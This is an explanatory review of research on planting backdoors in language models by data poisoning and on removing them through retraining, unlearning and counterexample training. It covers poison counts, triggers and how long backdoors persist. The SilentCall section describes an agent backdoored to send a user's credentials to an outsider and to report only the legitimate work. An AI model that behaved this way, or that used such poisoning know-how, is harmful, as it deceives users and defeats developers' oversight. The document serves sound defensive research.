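# Installing and removing language model behaviors with small sets of documents

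## What it means to install or remove a behavior

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that mixing 250 documents into training sets of billions of words installed a behavior in language models of several sizes. Nobody seems to have shown that 250 documents can remove a general tendency, such as flattery, that a model learned from ordinary data.

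A planted behavior differs in kind from a general tendency, and researchers use "removal" for at least three different operations. The contrast between installing and removing behaviors therefore does not establish that language models acquire bad habits easily and lose them with difficulty, though this may be true.

### How training changes a model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers called weights, which nobody sets by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that weights are the strengths of the connections between simple processing units, and that training algorithms adjust them when the model makes mistakes.

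During pretraining, a language model learns to continue almost any kind of writing by training on an enormous body of text for weeks or months. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller and more deliberately chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers or dangerous requests paired with refusals.

In both stages, the weights change through gradient steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts it (the loss), calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves all the weights slightly in that direction. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Pretraining covered 500 billion tokens (the short words and word fragments into which software cuts text) in batches of about 4.2 million, which makes roughly 119,000 gradient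 steps. Each batch contained 2,048 passages of 2,048 tokens, so a web page that filled one passage supplied about a two-thousandth of the text behind a single step. Fine-tuning batches are usually far smaller. Souly and colleagues used batches of 32 examples in their fine-tuning experiments, so each example made up about 3% of its batch, although fine-tuning also tends to move the weights less per step.

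A training document is one item in the collection, such as a web page, a news article or, in fine-tuning, often a single question with its answer. The size of a set of documents can mean the number of documents or their share of all the training data. A fixed number of documents makes up a smaller share of a larger training set. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in all. They made up 0.0035% of the data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold drop. If the attack had needed a fixed share of 0.1%, a figure from earlier work, the attacker would have had to write about 155,000 documents of that length for the largest model.

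### Behaviors, dispositions and backdoors

A behavior is something a model observably does on a definable class of inputs, such as giving quantities in grams whenever someone asks for a recipe. A disposition is a tendency that shows across many unrelated inputs. A flattering model, for example, praises a weak poem, agrees with a user's mistaken reading of a tax rule and calls a hopeless business plan promising. It is hard to list in advance the inputs on which it will flatter.

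A backdoor is a behavior installed to appear only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular word, phrase or feature. For example, a shop's chat assistant might answer normally until a customer's message includes the trigger "blue lantern", and then recommend one brand of shoes whatever the customer asked. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, the trigger also has to be rare in ordinary use. A common one would repeatedly activate the backdoor in front of users, who would become suspicious.

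*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains the nearest published counterpart to the distinction between behavior and disposition. The researchers built two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault so that it can be studied. One cheats on multiple-choice questions only when the prompt contains a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior researcher at MIT gave that answer. They fine-tuned the other only on insecure code, and it gives harmful responses to all sorts of open-ended prompts, such as suggesting expired medications to a user who says they are bored. This second model is an imperfect match for dispositions learned from ordinary data, because its broad fault came from deliberate training on bad examples. The comparison is still useful because the researchers applied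 the same methods to a fault with an identifiable cue and to one without.

### Three operations called removal

The most literal way to remove something from a model is to delete the documents that taught it and train a new model on the rest. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that the technical literature often calls this the "gold standard". Its appeal is that a document the new model never saw cannot have influenced its weights. But retraining is very expensive, and someone has to decide which documents to delete. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) gives the example of finding every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens, and points out that even a simple fact about who is president is scattered over news articles, books and casual messages. A disposition such as flattery isn't an item that can be looked up in the training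 set, so it isn't clear what one would search for.

Deleting a few documents can, in principle, change what a model learns from all the others. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) shows this with a small mathematical case in which two patterns could predict the right label. One of them, a shortcut, worked throughout the data. The other worked in most of the data but predicted the wrong label in the small remainder, and the researchers scaled the inputs so that its effects in the two groups cancelled out. A model trained on all the data relied on the shortcut and never learned the other pattern. Retraining without the remainder, which could be an arbitrarily small fraction of the data, made the second pattern dominant and the shortcut negligible. The researchers designed this case to produce the effect, and their experiments used image classifiers,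 so it is weak evidence of how often this happens with text.

Another method keeps the original training documents and trains the finished model further on counterexamples, which show the desired response where the unwanted one would otherwise occur. To stop the cheating described above, He and colleagues used 1,000 questions that contained a misleading hint and paired each with honest reasoning and the correct answer.

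Unlearning also starts from the finished model, and aims to make it act as if it had not seen certain data. Liu describes the target as a model that at least behaves like one retrained without them. A common method is gradient ascent, which runs the gradient step backwards on the documents to be forgotten, so that the model becomes worse at predicting them. Since this can damage much else, developers usually combine it with ordinary training on documents whose effects they want to keep. In the version that Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested, the training program minimizes

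$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

where the two terms are the model's losses on the two sets of documents.

Unlearning and counterexample training overlap in practice. Liu mentions an attempt to unlearn Harry Potter in which GPT-4 wrote alternative continuations for the training text, such as one where Harry studies baking instead of magic. These continuations are counterexamples, even though the method is called unlearning. The type of method matters when counting documents, because "250 documents" might mean 250 deleted from the training set, 250 new ones added, or 250 existing ones on which training runs in reverse, and there is no reason to expect all three methods to need the same number.

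### Suppression and erasure

Suppression stops a behavior from appearing, whether or not the model can still produce it. Erasure also requires that restoring the behavior be no easier than installing it in a model that never learned it.

Bogen and colleagues argue that removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs are different goals, and that achieving one does not guarantee the other. A model whose outputs no longer contain some piece of information may still carry it in its weights. If a developer deletes a particular phone number from the training data and retrains, the new model may still produce that number, because it has learned from other phone numbers what they look like. The same reasoning applies to dispositions. A model that never saw a flattering document might still learn to flatter by generalizing from politeness, salesmanship and letters of recommendation.

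Their notion of removal concerns which data influenced the weights, whereas erasure concerns how readily a behavior returns. An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why erasure needs its own test. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a comparison model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly, so that no test of outputs would detect the Korean. When they trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps, the bilingual model regained the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Since both copying models had learned to give the same answers, the difference must come from what the bilingual model's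 weights retained from its earlier training.

Dolgova and colleagues give a simple mathematical reason why such differences can stay hidden. Write a model's prediction as $f(x) = W^\top \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features that the model computes from an input $x$ and $W$ is the final layer, which turns features into predictions. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on the final layer, using a training example $x_i$, changes the prediction for $x$ by

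$$-\eta \, \big(\phi(x_i) \cdot \phi(x)\big) \, g_i$$

where $g_i$ records how the loss on $x_i$ responds to the prediction. Two models that make identical predictions have the same $g_i$. They need not have the same value of $\phi(x_i) \cdot \phi(x)$, which depends on the features underneath, and if that value differs (and $g_i$ is not zero) their predictions separate after a single step.

Suppression is not always shallow. For image generators, *UNO* (2025) reports that unlearned models regained forgotten celebrity-face attributes more readily than a retrained model, but were more resistant than the retrained model on handwritten digits. Depth can also vary within one procedure. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) examined models on the straight line between the original and unlearned weights, and found that they stopped reproducing the wording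 of the forgotten text before they showed deeper signs of forgetting. A method's label also does not reliably indicate its effect. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) found that alignment training could reduce toxic language, while unlearning could weaken the internal directions associated with it.

Liu argues that developers can accept a more lenient standard than erasure when they want to correct a model rather than honor someone's legal right to deletion, and that people happily deploy models they judge sufficiently safe. This seems right if the developer keeps the model private and never trains it again. The argument is less reassuring when anyone can download and fine-tune the model, so some researchers test for reactivation, the return of a suppressed behavior under further training.

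### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Most comparisons between installing and removing a behavior fail to meet at least one of four conditions. One example is the comparison between installing a behavior with 250 planted documents and removing an ingrained tendency to flatter.

A comparison of how many documents it takes to install and to remove a behavior should use the same behavior for both. Producing gibberish after a rare phrase and flattering people in every sort of conversation differ in how many inputs they affect and in how much other training data bears on those inputs. If one takes few documents to install and the other takes many to remove, the cause might be the difference between the behaviors rather than the difference between installing and removing. A cleaner experiment would install and remove the same backdoor, or the same disposition, and count the documents needed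 each way.

The stage of training should also match. The 250 documents installed their behavior during pretraining, mixed in with clean data, whereas most attempts at removal act on a finished model. Liu considers data from fine-tuning much easier to unlearn than data from pretraining. Removing a fault that a researcher recently added by fine-tuning may therefore be weak evidence that a fault learned from the web can be removed.

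Installers also have a large built-in advantage in knowing their target. An attacker picks the trigger and the response and can write every document to connect them, while a defender may know neither. He et al. assume that the developer has already identified the fault, but even so they could write targeted counterexamples only for the model that cheats on a hint. The broadly harmful model had no cue to write them around, so they used general safety data instead. If the broad fault proves harder to remove, some of the difficulty may come from the less targeted data rather than from how firmly the model holds the fault.

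The last condition, that installation and removal be judged by the same test of success, is probably the easiest to overlook. An installation usually counts as successful if the trigger produces the behavior right after training. Critics of a removal may ask that the behavior not appear on any input and not return after further training. If removal has to survive further training, installation should have to as well. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

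Even the immediate test needs a baseline. Before any tampering, GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models that He and colleagues used, switched to the planted wrong answer on 26.1% of the questions it otherwise got right. Training it to cheat raised the figure to 70.3%. A treatment that brought the figure back to 26% would have undone the installation completely, even though the figure would still be well above zero.

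*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) measures both learning and unlearning on the same material. Across 174 combinations of language and script, it tests how far knowledge that a model acquires by fine-tuning in one combination becomes available in the others, and how far unlearning in one carries over to the rest. In fewer than 20% of cases, unlearning blocked access to the knowledge through another language as fully as through the language of unlearning. The comparison with acquisition suggested that knowledge spread across languages more readily than its removal did. This is better evidence of a real difference between learning and unlearning than the contrast over 250 documents, though it concerns knowledge instead of dispositions and measures how far a change spreads, not how many documents the change takes.

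## Installing a trigger-activated behavior with 250 documents

Until 2025, researchers mostly measured poisoning attacks by the share of the training data that an attacker controlled. Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker with 0.1% of the pretraining data could install several kinds of backdoor. Rando and Tramèr (2023) found that poisoning less than about 5% of the human preference ratings that developers use to train assistants failed to produce a backdoor that worked on every request. Shares like 0.1% seemed attainable in theory, since Carlini and colleagues (2023) argued that an attacker might alter up to 6.5% of the text that training sets take from Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining collection.

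If an attack must poison a fixed share of the training data, larger models are safer because they train on more data. Zhang and colleagues could not test this in their earlier experiments because they trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so 0.1% was always the same amount of poisoned text. Some attacks during fine-tuning had succeeded with few poisoned examples. Wan and colleagues (2023), for example, needed as few as 100 to make the model T5 treat chosen phrases as negative. But according to Souly and colleagues, none of these studies had looked at how changing the mixture of clean and poisoned data affects success.

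### Seventy-two pretrained models

Souly and colleagues therefore fixed the number of poisoned documents and increased the amount of clean data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, which earlier research had found to be the most efficient use of computing power. The smallest model was trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, which made 24 combinations, and ran each three times with different random seeds.

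The model was meant to produce gibberish after a fixed trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers chose this crude behavior partly because it shows up in a model that has had no fine-tuning. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests would not be visible at this stage, because a model without safety training continues harmful text anyway.

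They measured gibberish by perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing blindly among 50 equally likely tokens. The test used 300 clean excerpts, which each model continued once with the trigger appended and once without it. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text had visibly broken down, and the researchers counted the attack as successful.

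The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size. With 250, the increase in perplexity at the end of training was above 200. This held even though the 250 documents made up a far smaller share of the larger models' training data.

The results varied with model size. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, published charts with its own account. In these, the 600M model with 250 documents finished at an increase of about 240, while the three larger models finished between roughly 400 and 500. If the effect depended on the documents' share of the training data, the 600M model should have shown the strongest effect.

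The same charts suggest that 250 is not a threshold, just the smallest successful number of the three that the researchers tried. In the runs with 250 documents, perplexity began to climb about 45% of the way through training for the 2B model, at 55 to 60% for the 7B and 13B models, and at about 75% for the 600M model. By then the models had seen roughly 110 to 190 poisoned documents. In the runs with 500 documents, perplexity began to climb after 100 to 125. The 100-document runs may therefore have ended only slightly too early.

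In the main comparison, the larger models had more weights as well as more data. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, so the extra weights might have strengthened the backdoor while the extra clean data weakened it, and the two effects might have cancelled out. The runs with half and double the usual data are a better test because they vary the amount of data while keeping the model size fixed. In the 600M model, the rise came after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether training covered 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. This fourfold range is modest, but the results don't suggest that clean data diluted the attack.

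### Gradient steps and crowded batches

Repeating full pretraining for every variation would have cost too much, so for the next experiments Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia 6.9B, an open model. Its developers had released its intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and everything needed to continue training from them. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. This is a more selective change than producing gibberish, because the model must still write sensibly in German.

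The researchers measured attack success rate and checked that the model stayed in English when the trigger was absent or the prompt contained a similar phrase instead. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, although those with a lower share had seen far more clean text.

In a separate test, the researchers checked whether a model that has already learned a great deal is harder to poison. They took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into Pythia's 143,000-batch training run and trained each on batches of only poisoned text, using the same learning rate (the size of the gradient steps) for all three. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches. The last checkpoint had trained on four times as much clean data as the first, but the extra data made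 no noticeable difference.

The concentration of poisoned examples within a batch did matter. The model needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up half of a batch than when they made up a tenth. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. Each batch supplies only one step, so concentrating the same number of examples in fewer batches gives the model fewer steps. Pythia's batches held 1,024 passages, so 1,024 poisoned passages supply two steps if they fill half of each batch and about ten if they fill a tenth. Each step starts from weights that the previous one has already changed.

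Souly and colleagues leave this hypothesis for others to test, and add that crowding should rarely affect a realistic attack. In a long pretraining run, 250 scattered documents would nearly all land in different batches, so the numbers of documents and poisoned steps would be almost the same. Their pretraining experiments therefore can't show which of the two is the real constant.

### Fine-tuning and the fitted formula

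Fine-tuning let Souly and colleagues vary the amount of clean data much more widely. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. The training sets held from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Some were harmless instructions with ordinary answers, and the rest were harmful requests, half of them with a refusal and half with the trigger and a compliant answer. Again the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, and a hundredfold increase in clean data changed it little. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

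They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. For the switch to German, attack success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The harmful-compliance backdoor needed more poisoned examples in GPT-3.5-turbo than in Llama. The researchers could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains the model.

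The learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the clean data did. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The number is therefore near-constant only when the training method stays the same.

In Llama, the position of the poisoned examples also mattered, and scattering them through the training set worked best. A block of 20 at the end of training failed, although 20 at the beginning left a backdoor that 10,000 examples of later training did not fully remove. Fewer poisoned examples were enough when the final block followed 1,000 clean examples instead of 10,000, so earlier clean data did make the backdoor harder to install in this arrangement. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suspect that the clean training moves the weights to a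 place from which the behavior is harder to learn.

To summarize the scattered case, they searched by computer for simple formulas that fit their measurements. For Llama the search produced

$$\text{ASR}(\beta, n) = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, $n$ is the number of examples in the training set and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned ones. With no poisons, $0.86^0 = 1$ and the formula gives $0.86/n$, which is practically zero. Each additional poison multiplies the exponent by 0.86, so the influence of $n$ fades quickly. With 20 poisons, $0.86^{20}$ is about 0.049. The predicted rate is $0.86 \times 1{,}000^{-0.049}$, or about 61%, for the smallest training set, and about 49% for the largest. With 50 poisons the exponent is about 0.0005, and both come out at about 86%, close to the formula's ceiling.

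| Poisoned examples (β) | Predicted ASR, n = 1,000 | Predicted ASR, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.6% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 61.3% | 48.9% |
| 30 | 79.8% | 75.9% |
| 50 | 85.7% | 85.5% |

Clean data thus makes some difference when the attacker has barely enough poisons, and almost none when there are plenty. Solving for $\beta$ gives the number of poisons needed for a chosen success rate:

$$\beta = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{\ln n}{\ln(0.86/\text{ASR})}\right)}{\ln(1/0.86)}$$

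For a rate of 80%, this comes to about 30 poisons with 1,000 training examples and about 34 with 100,000. The required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$, so squaring the size of the training set adds fewer than five poisons.

These figures are unreliable far outside the range of the experiments. Souly and colleagues warn that many different functions behave alike within that range, that adding or dropping a few measurements can change which equation the search returns, and that the result depends heavily on which mathematical operations they allow. Even inside the range, the published constants are rough. The formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, $(2/n)^{0.9^{\beta}}$, gives 80% success at about 32 poisons for 1,000 examples and 37 for 100,000, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90. Rounding may explain the gap, since a base of 0.94 would also appear as 0.9 and would give 54 and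 63. The fits are good evidence that $n$ matters little in these experiments, but they don't reliably predict the exact number of poisons a new case would need.

### A higher threshold for a different behavior

Gibberish, a change of language and compliance with harmful requests are all fairly simple responses to a conspicuous phrase. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tests a more demanding backdoor in agents that complete software tasks by issuing commands. Once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year, the agent was meant to send the user's credentials to an outsider while also issuing the command the user had asked for, and to mention only the legitimate work in its reply.

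Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, was fine-tuned 161 times on 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. The behavior counted as installed if the attack success rate was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached that rate, even though 750 is 49% of a training set with 795 benign conversations. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned conversations.

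A near-even mixture could still fail, which is strong evidence against share as the deciding quantity. Pallakonda and colleagues also grouped their runs by share and reported no steady trend, but this is a weaker argument. Runs with 35 to 45% poisoned data did succeed less often (6 of 17) than runs with 25 to 35% (22 of 48), but success rose with share overall, from none of the 18 runs below 15% to all four above 65%. Success should rise somewhat with share even if only the count matters, because runs with more poisoned examples tend to have a higher share of them.

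Near the threshold, results depended heavily on the random seed. At one combination of poisoned and benign data, four runs that differed only in seed ended with nearly the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A statement such as "this behavior takes 1,000 examples" therefore describes a rise in the probability of success more than a sharp boundary.

The behavior itself probably explains much of the gap between the 750 examples needed here and the 50 to 90 needed for GPT-3.5-turbo. An agent has to produce one specific extra command in the middle of real work, and the trigger is an ordinary date that it must tell apart from the other dates in its training data. But the two studies also used different models, training methods and definitions of success, and in Souly and colleagues' experiments, changing the learning rate alone changed the required number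 more than fourfold. Pallakonda and colleagues tested one family of models, one hidden command and one trigger. The earlier study's finding that the required number depends little on the amount of clean data carries over, but the number itself would have to be measured again for each behavior and training method.

Digital Trends reported in July 2026 that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, had fine-tuned an open model to write code with a serious security flaw using ten poisoned examples, far fewer than 250. The work reportedly took about an hour and cost less than $100. The article does not give a success rate or the rate at which the original model already wrote such code, so the demonstration is hard to compare with the controlled experiments.

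### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In the experiments so far, the clean data usually did not affect whether the attack succeeded. SilentCall's benign conversations did, however, clearly affect whether the behavior also appeared without the trigger. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the benign ones, 31 of 36 successfully poisoned models issued the hidden command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the benign ones, only 7 of 27 did. With the fewest benign conversations, the poisoned models issued the command on a median of 94% of requests without the trigger.

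Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which a backdoor formed only after they added clean data. The title refers to the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. In their main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can pick up another model's traits from such data if both started from the same weights.

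The fresh copy never answered ordinary questions in German when it was trained only on the 5,000 poisoned lists. When the researchers added 100,000 clean number lists, which the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Longer training does not explain the change, because the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German when training ran for as many steps as with the largest mixture. Twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time.

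In training sets of 30,000 examples, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were.

The effect also occurs without hidden signals in number lists. In another experiment, the poisoned examples gave users called Michael outdated nineteenth-century bird names, and the clean examples gave names from the same book that are still current. With 600 poisoned examples alone, at most 10% of the model's answers to general questions sounded as though they came from the nineteenth century. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9% when the prompt mentioned Michael, but the rate stayed low for other names. The researchers also reproduced the effect in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits.

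Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. Each contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so a model can connect the German trait with either. If it connects the trait with the task, the trait doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, which doesn't involve continuing lists of numbers. Clean examples contain the same task without the trait, so the name becomes the better predictor of the trait.

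The researchers put this into a regression model, a simple statistical model in which the task and the trigger each receive a numerical influence on the response and a penalty discourages large influences. The expected share of the trait that appears in conversation when the trigger is present is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poisoned task exactly. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how strongly the penalty discourages linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$ because the request for numbers takes up most of the prompt, while the trigger, a name, takes up very little, so linking the trait to the task requires a smaller change.

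With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an $L$ of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The formula also implies a minimum number of poisoned examples, since even unlimited clean data cannot raise $L$ above $1/(1 + c/n_p)$. With 100 poisoned examples, that limit is about 6%.

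The closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the constants for illustration. Experiments that changed one factor at a time provide stronger evidence. Removing the names from the prompts reduced German answers to zero in all nine settings tested, as did replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions. Replacing only half of the lists weakened the effect. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the trait.

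The regression wrongly predicts that poisoned examples alone can never transmit much of the trait. Another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning two small models, and the researchers did not test pretraining.

The same ambiguity may explain the SilentCall results. Pallakonda and colleagues tested their agents on the same kind of work as in training. A model that had linked the hidden command to that work rather than to the date would issue the command on ordinary requests, as the agents did when benign conversations were scarce. Clarke and colleagues tested on unrelated questions, which would not reveal a link to the training task.

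Their finding is also compatible with that of Souly and colleagues, who found that varying the amount of clean data made little difference. For Llama, most of the clean data they varied was harmless instructions, which have little in common with the poisoned requests. There were always as many harmful requests with refusals as poisoned examples, and the two are closely matched, so even the smallest training sets may have contained enough contrast. The poisoned answers also showed the target behavior directly, and a model can learn a response it is shown without first learning which feature predicts it.

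The type of clean data therefore matters to a defender. Clean examples without the trigger are not counterexamples to the behavior, and they may even help a model associate the behavior with its trigger.

### Larger models and later training

The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned during pretraining had 13 billion weights. Anthropic writes that it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models or for more harmful behaviors, such as writing vulnerable code or bypassing safety training, which earlier researchers had found harder to install than gibberish.

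Nor does a fixed number of documents seem likely to govern every kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied corrupted text that has no trigger and simply makes a model worse at predicting ordinary writing. They trained matched pairs of models with and without the corruption and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law,

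$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted share of the data, and $C$ and $a$ are constants that shift with the size of the model and the length of training. In this case the damage grows smoothly with the share, with no point at which it suddenly appears. Every ordinary document in the training set bears on how well a model predicts ordinary writing, while almost none bears on what should follow a rare trigger phrase.

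After pretraining, developers put a model through several more stages of training before releasing it. The most important gap in the 2025 study is that Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor from 250 pretraining documents survives a realistic version of these stages. In their small tests, a simplified form of alignment training greatly weakened the backdoors. Earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that made a model produce gibberish survived later training, but those that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

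Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor planted during pretraining can survive later training on clean data. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into agents through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, using only clean data. The backdoor was stronger in larger models. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model carried out the harmful action in at least one of 32 attempts on about 92% of test prompts, compared with about 10% for the other trigger, a rare string of characters.

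Most of those experiments used far more poison than 250 documents. Poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens takes 100 million tokens, while Souly and colleagues planted 420,000. The lowest share that Hu and colleagues tried, 0.0005%, is about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount Souly and colleagues used. At that share, Hu and colleagues report only that the largest model's attack success rate stayed above zero. Because all their models trained on the same amount of text, the experiment does not show whether the number of documents needed for the behavior to survive later training stays constant as the data grow.

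Survival may also depend on the kind of behavior the poison instills. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poisoned public discussions that shift a model's preference between two named entities. The shift needed no trigger and grew with the poisoned share of the data. In a model with 65 million weights, preference for the favored entity rose from 55.3% without poison to 58.3%, 64.8% and 73.9% at poisoned shares of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. After supervised fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues observed the opposite trend with size. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but clean fine-tuning has more opportunities to change a preference that shows in ordinary answers than a response that appears only after a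 trigger.

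## Removing an installed trigger

Further training weakened the backdoor in every removal experiment that Souly and colleagues ran, and in some it brought the attack success rate close to zero. The number of examples needed depended mainly on their content. Ordinary text took many thousands of examples to have much effect, whereas about a hundred examples that contradicted the installed behavior could sharply weaken the backdoor. These experiments used the backdoors that made models switch to German or comply with harmful requests. The researchers did not try to remove the gibberish backdoor from the 72 models they had pretrained from scratch, so it is unknown how easily that one can be removed.

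### Further training on clean data

Souly and colleagues first trained Pythia 6.9B until it switched to German after the trigger almost every time. They then continued pretraining on ordinary text without the trigger for at least 1,700 steps, or more than 1.7 million passages. The attack success rate fell slowly, and its speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier batches, even though all the mixtures had produced equally strong backdoors. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers chose not to generalize from only three mixtures.

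In a second test they took the checkpoint from 1,000 steps before the end of Pythia's pretraining, trained it on five batches of nothing but poisoned text, and then completed the original schedule on clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, $t$:

$$\text{ASR}(t) \approx A - B \log_{10} t$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in clean training removes the same number of percentage points. If the rate fell by 15 points between the first step and the tenth, for example, the next 15 points would take until step 100 and another 15 until step 1,000. The learning rate was at its lowest by this stage of pretraining, which probably slowed the decline further.

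Pretraining on clean text also made the backdoor harder to detect. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean pretraining soon corrected these mistakes while the real trigger still worked.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first on poisoned examples and the matching refusals, then on clean examples of harmless instructions. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. For a backdoor that took 100 poisoned examples to install, that is 1,000 clean examples for each poisoned one.

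The 20 poisoned examples that worked at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end probably left only a weak backdoor, since a caption in the paper calls poison at the start "mostly ineffective". This order effect also depends on the learning rate. When the learning rate declined steadily during fine-tuning, poison at the end failed because the last gradient steps were too small. Counterexamples added at the end of such a schedule would presumably fail for the same reason.

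### Counterexamples without the trigger

The most efficient removal in the study used what Souly and colleagues call simulated alignment. They treated answering in German as a stand-in for harmful behavior and prepared 2,000 questions in German with answers in English. These counterexamples only taught the model not to answer in German. They did not contain the trigger, and their questions were in a different language from the poisoned ones, which were in English.

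A developer in this position knows the bad behavior but not what triggers it. Developers are in roughly the same position in ordinary safety training, where they can collect dangerous requests and write refusals without knowing whether some secret phrase would make the model comply.

The researchers tried this on two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that they had poisoned with 90 and 180 examples out of 10,000. Between 50 and 100 counterexamples weakened the backdoor considerably, and at least 100 brought the attack success rate below 30%, though not to zero. Removal on this scale took about as many examples as installation. The content of the counterexamples seems to have mattered more than the extra training. The original 10,000 examples included more than 9,800 English questions with English answers, which did not prevent the backdoor, so another hundred like them would probably have done little.

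Training Pythia 6.9B on all 2,000 counterexamples brought the attack success rate almost to zero in 250 gradient steps, whether or not the researchers had first trained the model on 52,000 general instructions.

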